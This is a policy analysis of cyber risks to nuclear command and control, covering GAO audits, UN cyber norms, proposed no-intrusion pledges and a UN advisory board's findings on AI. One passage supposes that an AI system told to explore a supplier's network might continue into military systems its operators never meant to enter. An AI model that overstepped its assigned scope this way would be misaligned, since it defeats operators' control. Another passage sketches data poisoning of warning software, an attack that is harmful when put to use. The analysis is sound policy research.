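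A simple calculation shows how a shared system affects the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the intruder is preparing an attack, *C* the cost of dispersing the forces for no reason, and *L* the loss from waiting if an attack does come. Dispersal is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

If the satellites carried only conventional orders, *L* might be twice *C*, and dispersal would make sense once the probability of an attack was above 33%. If they also carried nuclear orders, the defender could lose its ability to retaliate, so *L* might be 20 times *C* and the threshold would fall below 5%. These figures are invented, but a larger *L* always lowers the threshold. A needless dispersal may also provoke the rival, and leaders who overlook this will underestimate *C* and disperse too early.

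This entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces also makes it harder to infer a rival's aim from where its code is found. Code in a purely conventional network would suggest a conventional aim, but in a shared network the aim could be conventional or nuclear. The rival may not even know that the satellites carry nuclear orders. For this reason, workshop participants named NC3's dependence on satellites as a particular concern.

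There are reasons to doubt that such a discovery would lead to war. Wan and colleagues note an argument that states are less likely to retaliate when they are uncertain who is responsible. Real intrusions have also passed without a known military confrontation. In December 2020 the United States discovered a long-running operation against the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that manages its nuclear stockpile. But there was no sign that the intruders had affected any weapons functions, and the United States was not in a military crisis with the state it blamed. The record therefore provides little evidence about how a state would react if it discovered an intrusion in an operational system during a crisis.

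### Proposals to limit interactions and their effects

Wan and colleagues set two aims: to reduce the number of interactions and to keep those that still happen from leading to nuclear use.

For the first aim, the study recommends regular tests of how well systems withstand intrusion, more variety among critical systems, and strict security standards for suppliers and subcontractors. Workshop participants suggested isolating the networks used to maintain nuclear weapons from civilian ones and allowing only a head of state to authorise cyber operations against targets such as NC3. Under this rule, the rival's leader in the hypothetical case would have had to weigh the risk before the intelligence service planted the code. States could go further and pledge not to target nuclear command at all.

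The second aim requires better communication. Governments could discuss which activities they regard as destabilising, announce large cyber exercises in advance, and set up hotlines for cyber incidents. Wan and colleagues argue that these talks must eventually include all nuclear-armed states, since the regular meetings of the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty leave out India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Some workshop participants thought states should accept a certain amount of spying as inevitable and agree on its limits. Within each state, trained operators should be ready to take over if an intruder disables an automated function. Wan and colleagues also mention the argument for taking weapons off high alert, which would give leaders more time to investigate.

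Most of the proposals for communication would require states to reveal their weaknesses to potential adversaries, which workshop participants doubted they would do. If the defender had told its rival which satellites carried nuclear orders, the rival could have avoided them, but it would also have had a list of valuable targets. Limits on spying would be hard to verify because the same code can be used for spying or attack. In 2015, the United States and China promised not to steal each other's intellectual property by cyber means, and three years later the United States accused China of breaking the promise.

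Separate networks, approval by the head of state and better training look more achievable than an exchange of secrets, because a government can adopt them alone and benefits even if its rivals do nothing. However, rivals cannot see most of these measures and will not be reassured by them.

### Public evidence of weaknesses

It is hard to tell from public sources whether an intruder could reach such systems. The most detailed test results are in GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit that reviewed reports of security tests carried out between 2012 and 2017 on American weapons under development. Testers routinely found flaws serious enough to endanger a weapon's mission, using only fairly simple tools. In one case, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day.

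The defenders' reactions were just as worrying. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another team restarted a system, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. In one system the intrusion alarm was always red, so people had learned to ignore it. Repairs were also slow. In one case, the developers had corrected only one of 20 flaws identified in an earlier assessment. If nuclear systems have similar problems, a state might discover an intruder only by luck and long after the intrusion, as in the hypothetical case.

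However, GAO did not name the weapons, so its results are not a finding about nuclear forces. It warned that its examples did not apply to all systems, and developers may have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service. Some programme officials also called the tests unrealistic because testers were given information an enemy would not have. Test organisations replied that an enemy would have far more time. One team had only 41 hours with a system, while an enemy could spend months or years on it. The tests could therefore have either overstated or understated the danger.

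GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) is closer to the subject, but it examined management at the NNSA and did not test any systems by trying to break into them. The auditors checked six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risk and monitoring it continuously. The NNSA had not fully adopted any of them for its manufacturing equipment and building controls. It had adopted most of them for the information technology inside or in contact with weapons, but it had no strategy for the risks specific to that technology. Three of its seven main contractors did not think they had to oversee their subcontractors' security. By September 2024 the NNSA had carried out all nine of GAO's recommendations.

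A later GAO report found that the NNSA was still trying to list the systems that might be vulnerable, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*. The DoD Office of Inspector General has since announced a review of how well the department reduces cyber risks to "high-risk" nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems. The January 2026 announcement, *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity*, contains no findings.

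Ünal and Lewis took a broader view, listing 13 areas that might be open to attack, including links between command centres, weather data and the positioning data that submarines use. They were especially concerned about suppliers. Most countries buy computer chips on the world market, where someone could tamper with them before delivery. Intruders had also breached large American defence contractors several times by 2011. The list shows where a weakness could matter, but not that one exists. Most of the evidence comes from the United States because other nuclear-armed states publish little.

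Some of this evidence is also disputed. Ünal and Lewis cite a finding that an internet connection had left American missile silos potentially vulnerable, but Knight-Boyle describes the old equipment as having no such connection. The nearest known case of an operation against nuclear delivery systems is also uncertain. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that American sabotage might have contributed to one North Korean missile failing 88% of its tests. The United States has not claimed responsibility, and missiles in development often fail without sabotage.

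The Chatham House work does not independently confirm UNIDIR's. The list of 13 areas first appeared in a UNIDIR publication, and Wan and his co-authors thanked Beyza Ünal, who later moved to UNODA, for contributing to their paper. These texts agree partly because they come from a small circle of specialists who advise one another.

### Why civilian nuclear sites are a different problem

Wan and colleagues describe Stuxnet, the best-known cyber operation in the nuclear field, most fully in an appendix on "nuclear-adjacent" cases. The malware wore out uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while sending false signals to hide the damage from the control room. By November 2009, months before it came to light, it had reportedly disabled a fifth of the plant's capacity. Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel, neither of which has claimed responsibility.

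An attack on an enrichment plant or a power reactor can destroy equipment or, at worst, release radiation, but it does not threaten a state's ability to retaliate or put a president under pressure to decide within minutes. When Stuxnet hit Iran's enrichment plant, Iran had no nuclear weapons to fear losing. Wan and colleagues say it is difficult to draw conclusions about escalation from such cases. Stuxnet does show that false readings can mislead operators for a long time, which would be more dangerous in a warning centre.

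### AI systems that find and exploit software flaws

When UNIDIR published its paper, finding and exploiting serious software flaws still took skilled people a long time. AI systems can now do much of this work on ordinary software with little human help. In *Cyber Armageddon*, Ünal wrote that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would require extraordinary capabilities that only states have, and virtual or physical access to closed networks. AI reduces the need for skilled people much more than it reduces the need for access.

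The parts of the nuclear enterprise most exposed to this change are those that resemble ordinary businesses, such as the companies that design, supply and maintain the equipment. Many weapon systems also use commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws, according to Pentagon reports cited by GAO. An AI system that finds a flaw in a common product may therefore have found one inside a weapon. It can also work without a break, so more attackers could keep up their efforts for months, longer than GAO's testers had.

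Success against ordinary software does not measure the risk to an isolated warning or command network. Developers and outside evaluators usually test an AI system on software that it can run and probe as often as it likes. Someone attacking an isolated military network may have no copy to practise on and may not know what software it uses. The attacker also needs a way in, such as through a supplier, an insider or a maintenance visit, and may never learn whether the attempt worked. A high test score is evidence of skill, which is only part of what such an attack requires. Military systems could still be vulnerable even if AI systems scored poorly, because GAO's testers succeeded with basic tools. To measure the risk directly, authorised testers would have to use AI systems to attack realistic copies of command networks, and governments would almost certainly keep the results secret.

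Defenders can use the same AI systems to find flaws before attackers do, but this helps only if someone then repairs them. The case in which developers had fixed one of 20 known flaws suggests that repairing flaws can take longer than finding them. Military systems that must run all the time are especially hard to change. GAO found that some had not undergone security tests, in part because officials feared that testing would disrupt operations.

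AI also makes it harder to interpret an intrusion. A sophisticated operation has usually pointed to a state, but it is weaker evidence of one if small groups can mount such operations. An AI system told to explore a supplier's network might continue into a military system that its operators never meant to enter. In the hypothetical case, the defender's engineers would find the same code in the same satellite network, and the rival's leaders could truthfully deny having ordered anyone to put it there.

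## The UN cyber security groups and proposals to keep nuclear command off limits

States that wanted to promise not to attack each other's nuclear command would need a forum to agree on the wording. The obvious one is the UN's negotiation on ICT security, which began in 2004 with the first group of experts. Governments there have agreed on eleven voluntary rules and set up a directory of officials to contact after a cyber incident, but they have hardly discussed nuclear command.

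### From expert groups to a permanent forum

Russia raised cyber security at the General Assembly in 1998, and SIPRI counts six groups of governmental experts that have met since 2004. The first group and the fifth, which ended in 2017, could not agree on a report. A sixth expert group and an open-ended working group then ran side by side, and a second working group followed from 2021 to 2025. *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026), a chapter of UNIDIR's history of the second working group, traces how the agreed list of threats grew.

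| Consensus report | Body | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Second expert group | Use of ICTs in armed conflict, for intelligence and by terrorists; attacks on critical infrastructure; disruption of supply chains |
| 2013 | Third expert group | Mistaken attribution and unintended escalation |
| 2015 | Fourth expert group | Military ICT capabilities; eleven voluntary norms |
| 2021 | First working group | Harm to healthcare, energy and water supplies |
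| 2021 | Sixth expert group | Guidance on applying the norms; few new threats |
| 2025 | Second working group | AI, ransomware for hire, commercial intrusion tools; a permanent forum |

The group that wrote the norms had members from 20 countries, including every nuclear-armed state except India and North Korea, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). One of Pakistan's two experts came from the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that runs the country's nuclear arsenal. Ignorance therefore probably doesn't explain why the group did not address nuclear command.

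Burhan Gafoor of Singapore chaired the second working group, which adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. Governments endorsed the report without a vote on 1 December in the UN General Assembly resolution *Open-ended Working Group* (2025). This cleared the way for the group's successor, usually called the Global Mechanism.

The Global Mechanism is permanent and works by consensus. It covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for states with weak defences, and it will hold a plenary every year and a review conference every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. Egriselda López of El Salvador chaired the first substantive plenary from 20 to 24 July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* describes two thematic groups. Australia and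 Egypt lead the group on emerging threats and technologies that affect critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group on the skills and institutions needed to protect that infrastructure. Both groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. They can only send draft recommendations to a plenary, so the Mechanism is unlikely to adopt any before 2027.

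Delegations discussed procedure for part of the first plenary. Nicaragua and Venezuela wanted all members to approve the leaders of the thematic groups, and several delegations complained that states' objections had shut out non-governmental organisations. A single objection is enough to hold up an organisation's accreditation. Excluding these organisations matters for nuclear command because much of the public research on its cyber weaknesses comes from outside governments. Chatham House, which published Ünal and Lewis's paper, was among those that raised the problem. Global Partners Digital (2026), which follows the talks, warned that reading consensus as unanimity could slow the Mechanism down and dilute its results.

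### What the reports contain on nuclear command and AI

Neither the 2015 report nor the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) discusses nuclear weapons or their command systems. Persi Paoli and his co-authors do not include the subject among the themes of the other reports or in their list of seven issues that states raised repeatedly but the agreed texts of 2021–2025 softened or left out. Its absence from that list is more telling, because consensus reports often leave out what delegates discussed at length. In 2021, for example, the first working group's report dealt with election interference only in general or technical terms, while the chair's separate summary recorded a much fuller debate.

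The second working group came closest to discussing nuclear weapons when it debated cryptocurrency theft. Some delegations used a March 2024 report by the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea to link such theft to weapons of mass destruction. South Korea, Japan, Australia and the United States took up this link, while Russia, North Korea and others objected to widening the group's remit to cryptocurrency. The group's final report mentions cryptocurrency theft but not weapons of mass destruction.

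A few passages apply to nuclear command without mentioning it. The 2015 report includes a warning about "destabilizing misperceptions" and the difficulty of tracing an incident to its source. In 2025 states agreed that the spread of intrusion tools could contribute to unintentional escalation. They also called for better protection of communications satellites, some of which may carry nuclear orders, but their stated concern was telecommunications and the internet.

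The 2015 report does not mention AI. States in the working group discussed it more after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Germany, Japan, France and others raised the risks of autonomous decision-making, while China, Russia and others worried that the discussion would intrude on other UN processes. In the final report, states called technologies "neutral in and of themselves" and noted that language models had made malicious activity easier, for instance through AI-generated malware and deepfakes. They also wanted to secure AI systems and their training data, including against data poisoning.

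This covers AI as a tool for attackers and as a target. It leaves out AI that interprets warning data or advises a leader, where a cyber operation combined with automation bias could create a false belief about an attack. The July 2026 plenary had a similar focus. France, Japan and Brazil, among others, described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for software flaws and speeds up operations. Some delegations again asked the Mechanism not to duplicate AI discussions elsewhere in the UN.

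### The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure

The closest thing to a rule protecting nuclear command is norm (f) of 2015, one of several norms the United States had promoted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. Under this norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that breaches international law and either "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs the use of such infrastructure "to provide services to the public".

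Because the norm refers to international law, it covers only conduct that is already unlawful. A government claiming self-defence can therefore argue that the norm does not apply. A military command system is also normally a lawful target in an armed conflict, so the norm would give nuclear command the least protection during a war, when an attack on it would be most dangerous.

The norm also applies only to operations that cause damage or impairment. Copying messages causes neither, nor does dormant code until someone activates it. In the hypothetical case of the satellite network, where engineers find unfamiliar code during a border dispute, the intruder would not yet have clearly broken the norm.

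The norm's phrase about services to the public causes a further problem, because a warning radar serves a government and its armed forces. But the phrase may apply only to impairing infrastructure, in which case the norm would cover intentional damage to any critical infrastructure, whether or not the public uses it. The summary at the front of the 2015 report supports this broader reading, since it restates the norm without mentioning public services, but a summary is weak evidence of what 20 governments meant by the text they negotiated.

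It is also unsettled whether a military system can count as critical infrastructure. The two reports do not exclude it, and states repeated in 2025 that each decides which infrastructure it designates as critical. Some had wanted a closer definition, but others opposed it. A government could therefore declare its NC3 critical. However, the sectors that delegations usually named, such as healthcare, energy, finance and communications, mainly serve civilians. A designation also does little to restrain other states unless they know about it. The 2015 report invites governments to share the categories of infrastructure they consider critical, and naming NC3 as a category would reveal much less than listing its parts.

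Norm (k) would be a better model for a rule on nuclear command. Under this norm, states should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised computer emergency response teams, which handle cyber incidents. It covers a particular kind of system, whether or not the operation is otherwise unlawful or affects the public. In return, states should not use these teams for malicious activity abroad. A rule on nuclear command could include a similar condition, such as that states do not use the protected systems to run conventional attacks.

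### How the contact directory would work after an intrusion

The 2015 group also recommended a directory of officials whom governments could contact about serious cyber incidents. The directory launched on 9 May 2024. Each state names diplomatic and technical contacts, and the UN Secretariat sends them a "ping" every six months to see whether they respond. In March 2025 the chair ran simulation exercises over four days so that officials could practise both roles.

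In the satellite case, the defender's technical contact could write to a counterpart in the country where the intrusion seemed to originate. States agreed that technical requests should be factual and objective, so the message would describe the code and ask the other side to investigate, without accusing it of an attack. The UN Secretariat has drafted an optional template for such messages. Meanwhile, the diplomatic contact could explain to the rival's foreign ministry how serious the matter was. Under norm (h), the other state should respond to an appropriate request to stop malicious activity coming from its territory.

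Norm (b) of the 2015 report also advises the defender to consider the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences before drawing conclusions. The report adds that an operation's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame that country's government. This is good advice for ministers who already suspect their rival, but it gives them no way to find out who is responsible.

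The directory's main advantage is that the defender could contact a third country that the code came from or passed through, even if the two countries had no hotline. This would be especially useful if criminals or a badly supervised AI system had caused the intrusion, because the third country's government might then be willing to help.

The directory is weakest where the target is nuclear. Contacts do not have to answer, and as of July 2025 some states had not named one. The official who receives the message may know nothing about the operation, because intelligence services do not normally tell foreign ministries or emergency response teams about every implant. The official could then sincerely deny the operation and appear to be lying. By using the directory, the defender would also reveal that it had found the code. The directory may help with an intrusion that engineers investigate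 over days, but it is far too slow for a missile warning that a president has to judge in minutes.

States have been reluctant to share this kind of information. Kenya proposed a voluntary UN repository of cyber threats that would not assign blame. Many delegations were interested, but none of the consensus reports included the proposal. Persi Paoli and colleagues say this is partly because of fears of politicisation and partly because much information on vulnerabilities would be classified. Governments would be especially reluctant to share details of a flaw in nuclear command.

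Improving the directory is one of the few aims that rival camps support. At the July 2026 plenary, Russia pressed for a better directory along with legally binding agreements on information security, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The European Union wanted states to implement existing confidence-building measures early, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*.

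### Kiribati and the side event of July 2025

Kiribati, a Pacific island country without nuclear weapons, is the state most clearly linked to the issue in the working group. On 11 July 2025, the day the working group adopted its final report, Kiribati's UN mission held a side event with Youth for Privacy and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament organisation. Christian Ciobanu, who spoke for both the foundation and the mission, described Kiribati's concern about malicious use of ICTs against command-and-control systems.

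Among the other speakers, Noa Scheuer of the International Committee of the Red Cross discussed the law on nuclear weapons and cyber threats to civilian plants, including ransomware that affected systems at Chernobyl in 2017. Ivana Nikolic Hughes, the foundation's president, called for human safeguards. Joon Baek of Youth for Privacy warned about opaque algorithms and the recruitment of young people into cybercrime. The panel ended with a call to eliminate nuclear arsenals and bring disarmament into cyber security policy. The foundation's account does not mention a pledge to keep nuclear command off limits.

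Kiribati had little presence in the negotiations, which do not include side events. By UNIDIR's count, it spoke about threats once during the working group's existence, compared with 44 times for Russia. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2024), a summary of the meeting on 2 December 2024, records Kiribati's appeal for help in building cyber defences. Kiribati has been more outspoken about AI. In a 2025 statement, it said that "artificial thinking machines" in nuclear command worried it as a small state affected by 33 nuclear tests.

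Before the March 2023 session, Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, told the working group's chair that the group had not extensively considered cyber risks to other fields, such as the nuclear sector and outer space. She spoke mainly about civilian nuclear technology (Pytlak, in *Cyber Threats to International Peace & Security*). The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Cyber attacks on command and control infrastructure greatest nuclear risk, expert survey* (2026) polled the network's members and found that nine in ten saw cyber attacks on nuclear command as the most dangerous trend in emerging technology. The members are not a random sample, but they include current and former officials.

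### Versions of a pledge

The most detailed proposal comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that brought together non-governmental experts from the United States and Russia in 2020 and 2021. They made six recommendations to the two governments:

- Refrain from cyber interference in nuclear weapons and related systems, including command, communications, delivery and warning.
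- Look for ways to reduce the overlap between conventional and nuclear systems.
- Keep improving the security of their own nuclear systems, including through reviews that each side carries out alone.
- Be more open and communicate more when tension rises.
- Require the same level of approval for a cyber operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent as for the use of nuclear weapons.
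- Give up policies that threaten a nuclear response to a cyberattack.

In the United States, the fifth recommendation would mean a decision by the president. The sixth would narrow American policy, which allows nuclear use in extreme circumstances that may include major non-nuclear attacks.

In his commentary for the European Leadership Network, Wan suggested the looser approach of political declarations that nuclear command is off limits, as a basis for later formal agreements. Some arms control specialists want a broader ban on all offensive cyber operations against nuclear forces. Speakers at the October 2025 UN youth forum also supported a pledge.

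The main argument for the broadest version is that a victim cannot tell spying from sabotage, a problem known as the cybersecurity dilemma. Paul Meyer, a former diplomat at Simon Fraser University in Canada, therefore concludes that any cyber operation against nuclear forces is fraught with risk (Meyer (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Weapons*). Members of the working group, by contrast, often settled disputes by judging incidents by their effects, such as the loss of essential services, which helped the group reach agreement. But an intrusion into nuclear command could be disastrous before it had any technical effect, if a government discovered it and acted out of fear.

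The wording would determine how much a pledge changed:

| Operation | 2015 norm | Pledge against interference | Pledge against any intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying messages from a nuclear command network | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Planting dormant code in it | Unclear | Disputed | Forbidden |
| Blinding a warning radar | Forbidden only if the radar counts as critical infrastructure and the attack is unlawful | Forbidden | Forbidden |
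| Jamming a commercial satellite that also carries nuclear orders | Forbidden if unlawful | Depends on whether the pledge covers shared systems | Depends on whether the pledge covers shared systems |

### Objections and replies

Verification is the most obvious difficulty. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot confirm that a command network contains no code hidden by a foreign intelligence service. No state would open its own network to a rival's inspectors, and the rival would not hand over its hacking tools. Supporters can reply that none of the eleven existing norms has a verification system either. The defender's own security teams also provide a partial check, since each implant they find is evidence of a possible breach of the pledge. A pledge can also restrain a government without inspection, because officials who oppose a risky operation can cite it and because the approval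 rule forces a leader to consider the danger. These replies are reasonable for a government that means to comply, but such checks offer little protection against one that does not.

Intelligence agencies have another reason to object. Governments spy on rival nuclear forces to get early warning of an attack, and what they learn is sometimes reassuring. Some may also want to keep the option of sabotage, which the United States has already used if the disputed reports about North Korea's failed missile tests are correct. A pledge that banned only interference would let the spying continue, but a victim who found an intruder could not tell whether the aim was spying or sabotage. A ban on all intrusion would address this problem, but governments would lose intelligence that satellites and other sources could only partly replace.

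A ban that deterred only spies could make each discovered intrusion more alarming. Suppose that without a ban, defenders would find 100 intrusions over some period, 98 for espionage and two to prepare for an attack. The chance that any one intrusion was preparation for an attack would be 2%. If the ban cut the espionage cases to ten but did not deter the other two, defenders would find only 12 intrusions, and the chance would rise to 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. In the earlier calculation for a shared satellite network, a government had reason to disperse its forces once this chance exceeded about 5%.

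These numbers are invented, and the result depends on who obeys the pledge. If it cut both kinds of intrusion by nine-tenths, the chance would stay at 2%, but discoveries would fall from 100 to ten. The approval rule is useful here because it covers preparations for sabotage as well as espionage that could disrupt a system. The pledge would also make a channel for asking about discoveries more important, since a government that took the pledge seriously would be more alarmed by an apparent breach.

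It is hard to define what is off limits when nuclear and conventional forces share systems. An attacker may not know that a satellite carries nuclear orders. A pledge covering every shared system would let a state protect much of its conventional military by sending a few nuclear messages through those systems, but a pledge limited to purely nuclear systems would leave out some of the most important satellites. NTI's experts paired the pledge with a recommendation to reduce the overlap, which is the right remedy but would take years and a great deal of money. Meanwhile, states could start with functions that are easy to name, such as detecting missile launches, without publishing a list of equipment. An attacker might still not recognise some of the systems that perform those functions.

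Meyer admits that states' adherence to the 2015 norms is "not stellar" and that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for covert operations. But a state that breaks into a rival's nuclear command risks a nuclear war in which it would also suffer, whereas a state that steals commercial secrets gains from the theft and its victim can usually do little. Rivals therefore share an interest in leaving nuclear command alone, though a leader who expected war anyway might not see it that way. A pledge by states also does not bind criminals, although the existing norms help a little by asking governments not to knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful operations.

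### How states could adopt a pledge

One way to put nuclear command off limits to cyber operations would be to add a twelfth norm through the Global Mechanism. States reaffirmed in 2025 that they could develop new norms over time, and the thematic group on emerging threats and critical infrastructure could discuss this one. But any state could block it. Governments also disagree about what should come first. In December 2024, Brazil, Britain and Estonia stressed putting the existing norms into practice, while China proposed new rules on critical infrastructure. Russia's demand for binding agreements could turn a proposal for a short voluntary promise into a dispute about treaties.

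The United States and Russia could also start by themselves, as they seemed ready to do in 2021. That June, President Joe Biden gave President Vladimir Putin a list of critical infrastructure sectors that he wanted "off-limits" to cyber operations. A few months later, the two countries submitted a joint General Assembly resolution on responsible behaviour in cyberspace, with 104 co-sponsors. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. NTI published its experts' recommendations during the war, partly so the ideas would be ready when relations improved.

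A government could also make the promise on its own. In November 2025, Meyer noted that the states able to implement a ban had not taken up the idea.

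## The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters and its 2025 report on new technologies

Governments hardly discussed nuclear command in the UN's cyber negotiations, but in July 2025 the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters warned that malicious cyber activity against nuclear command or warning systems would be "extremely escalatory". It also named AI and ICT in nuclear weapon systems as one of four combinations of technology that needed urgent attention. The Board gave almost no evidence for these judgements, and none of its 17 recommendations mentions nuclear weapons.

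The General Assembly created the Board in 1978. *Celebrating 45 years of the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (Oosterwijk, 2023) explains that the Secretary-General chooses the members and asks them for advice on particular topics, and that the Board meets twice a year. Members serve in a personal capacity, but former members recall in the same volume that politics still intruded. Kate Dewes, a peace educator from New Zealand who served until 2013, wrote that the Board's reports were sometimes the "lowest common denominator" of the discussion. Togzhan Kassenova, a scholar of nuclear politics who served until 2015, remembered ambitious recommendations failing because of political differences. Many members at that time were also their countries' ambassadors to the Conference on Disarmament, a deadlocked negotiating forum in Geneva. That practice has mostly ended, though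 the war in Ukraine still caused heated debates after 2022. Strong wording in a Board report has therefore probably survived objections, and an omission may reflect disagreement as easily as lack of interest.

### Cyber and nuclear threats in the Board's earlier work

The Board took up cyber security several times in the 2010s, mainly as a terrorist threat to nuclear facilities. In 2014, members were unsure of their role because the UN's governmental experts were already working on the subject. According to the UN report on that year's sessions, they agreed to avoid duplicating other bodies' work but could still examine aspects those bodies had not addressed. Nuclear command was one such aspect, but the Board did not choose it. The UN lists the Board's 2015 topics as arms control as a way of managing conflict, non-state actors, and the humanitarian consequences of nuclear use.

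In 2016 the Board discussed the links between cyber security, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative briefed the members, emphasizing nuclear security. According to the United Nations, the members noted that no single part of the UN was responsible for addressing these links, and narrowed their future work to terrorist cyberattacks on nuclear facilities and cyber threats to biosecurity.

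The Board's agenda first included AI in January 2017, as a separate topic from terrorist cyberattacks. Kim (2017) reports that members thought AI could have a revolutionary effect on international security. UNODA's *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2018) lists a broader item on science and technology for the following year. In 2019, members called for urgent efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear use. They also wanted arms control to take full account of cyberspace, outer space and AI, but the United Nations report does not explain how these might affect nuclear risk.

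AI, cyber operations and nuclear risk had all been on the Board's agenda by 2019, but mostly as separate topics. The work on terrorism contains little about nuclear command.

### The foresight exercise

Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Board to spend 2024 and 2025 on a strategic foresight exercise about science and technology, looking ahead to the UN's centenary in 2045. The interim report, published in July 2024 as document A/79/240, sets out the mandate, which was to identify trends that affect peace and security, explore how new technologies interact with weapons, trace the knock-on effects and propose responses.

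UNIDIR and UNODA designed the exercise around a "futures wheel". Participants write a trend at the centre, its direct consequences around it, and then the consequences of those consequences, both good and bad. For example, if the trend were AI in missile warning, a direct consequence might be faster assessments. Military planners might then allow the president less time to decide, and a rival might respond by putting its missiles on higher alert. On another branch, faster assessments could give leaders more time to think.

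This method helps people find consequences they might otherwise miss, but it does not estimate how likely they are. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a chance of only 12.5%, but the wheel does not show that the chain is less likely than a single step.

The Board had four three-day sessions to cover eight fields, from quantum technologies to the 3D printing of small arms. Its final report, published in July 2025 as A/80/240, lists the people who briefed the Board. They included officials from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the bodies that monitor the bans on nuclear tests and chemical weapons. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, joined a discussion on AI. The researchers included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Dmitry Stefanovich of the Russian Academy of Sciences and Cindy Vestergaard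 of the Stimson Center. Nobody on the list came from a military command or an AI company, so the Board had to rely on outside observers and its own members for knowledge of how nuclear command works.

Several members also gave presentations or wrote papers. D. B. Venkatesh Varma, a retired Indian ambassador, argued that the Board should study how technologies interact as well as examining them individually. Anton Khlopkov, from Moscow, thought that AI could improve early warning but that its misuse could make strategic systems more vulnerable. Rose Gottemoeller, the former American arms control negotiator, warned that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could make nuclear decisions less predictable and so weaken deterrence. Zeng, the guest speaker on military AI, pointed out that human control does not always lead to a good outcome, for example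 when the person has too much information to handle.

In the interim report, Board members discussed how AI combined with nuclear weapons could make states feel compelled to use nuclear weapons first. The final report leaves this out and warns more generally of miscalculation and escalation. It is more specific about cyber operations, adding the warning about activity against nuclear command. The Board did not explain either change.

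### What the Board found about nuclear weapons

Four paragraphs of the final report contain the main findings on AI, cyber operations and nuclear weapons:

- **Paragraph 27:** AI in NC3 could compress the time for decisions and lead to miscalculation and escalation in a crisis. Data poisoning and "black box" decisions could undermine traditional notions of command and control.
- **Paragraph 37:** Four combinations of technology need urgent attention. One is the integration of AI and ICT with nuclear weapon systems. The others involve autonomous weapons, outer space and the life sciences.
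- **Paragraph 38:** AI in NC3 could reduce human oversight and make miscalculation and unintended escalation more likely. Human involvement and control remain essential until states eliminate nuclear weapons. Malicious cyber activity against command systems, warning networks or "missile launch protocols" could compromise decisions in a crisis and would be extremely escalatory.
- **Paragraph 46:** Structured dialogue on combining digital technologies with existing weapons is lagging behind. Their combination with nuclear weapons is a source of "immediate concern".

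The Board cited no sources in these paragraphs, so the nuclear findings rest on the judgement of its members and whatever the briefers told them. It did cite research elsewhere. For example, it supported its warning about "mirror bacteria", a possible product of synthetic biology, with an article by 38 scientists in the journal *Science*.

| Claim | Support in the two reports | Condition for the claim to hold |
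|---|---|---|
| AI in NC3 compresses decision time | A remark that AI-enabled actions could outpace people | Leaders do not get the time that faster analysis saves |
| Data poisoning undermines command | General remarks on military AI | An intruder can reach the training data |
| Opaque systems undermine command | None specific to NC3 | Officers rely on output they cannot question |
| AI in NC3 reduces human oversight | Remarks on automation bias and overload | People defer to software even on nuclear decisions |
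| Cyber activity against NC3 is extremely escalatory | None | The victim discovers it and assumes hostile intent |

The claim about time is most plausible for software that takes action. If automated systems on both sides responded to each other within seconds, people might learn of an escalation only after several rounds. The claim is weaker for software that only analyses data, because such software might save leaders time. The Board did not say which kind it meant.

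Data poisoning, the altering of an AI system's training data, is the most direct link between AI and cyber operations, because an intruder may have to break into a network or a supplier to do it. Warning software would probably learn from stored sensor readings and simulated attacks. An intruder could relabel some simulated launches as sunlight on clouds, so that the finished software ignored similar real launches. The effect might appear only years later, and the sensors would show no fault. The Board did not describe such a case or discuss how well armed forces protect their training data.

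A commander who cannot find out why software reports an attack cannot easily judge whether the report is accurate, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for a decision based on it. Older systems could be opaque too. NORAD, for example, could not reproduce its error of November 1979.

The Board's warning about automation bias gives the claim about oversight some indirect support, but it concerned AI on the battlefield. A president might trust software less than a soldier would because so much is at stake, or more because there is so little time. The interim report also called for an adequate definition of human control, which the final report does not provide. Without one, a government could claim to meet the standard by having a person approve whatever the software recommends.

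The Board used its most confident language about "malicious" cyber activity, saying it "would be" extremely escalatory. Outside evidence is mixed. American doctrine allows for a nuclear response, but known intrusions into nuclear agencies have not led to military confrontations. It is also unclear whether "malicious" activity includes spying. If it covers only sabotage, the warning omits a danger identified in UNIDIR's work, that a government might mistake spying for sabotage.

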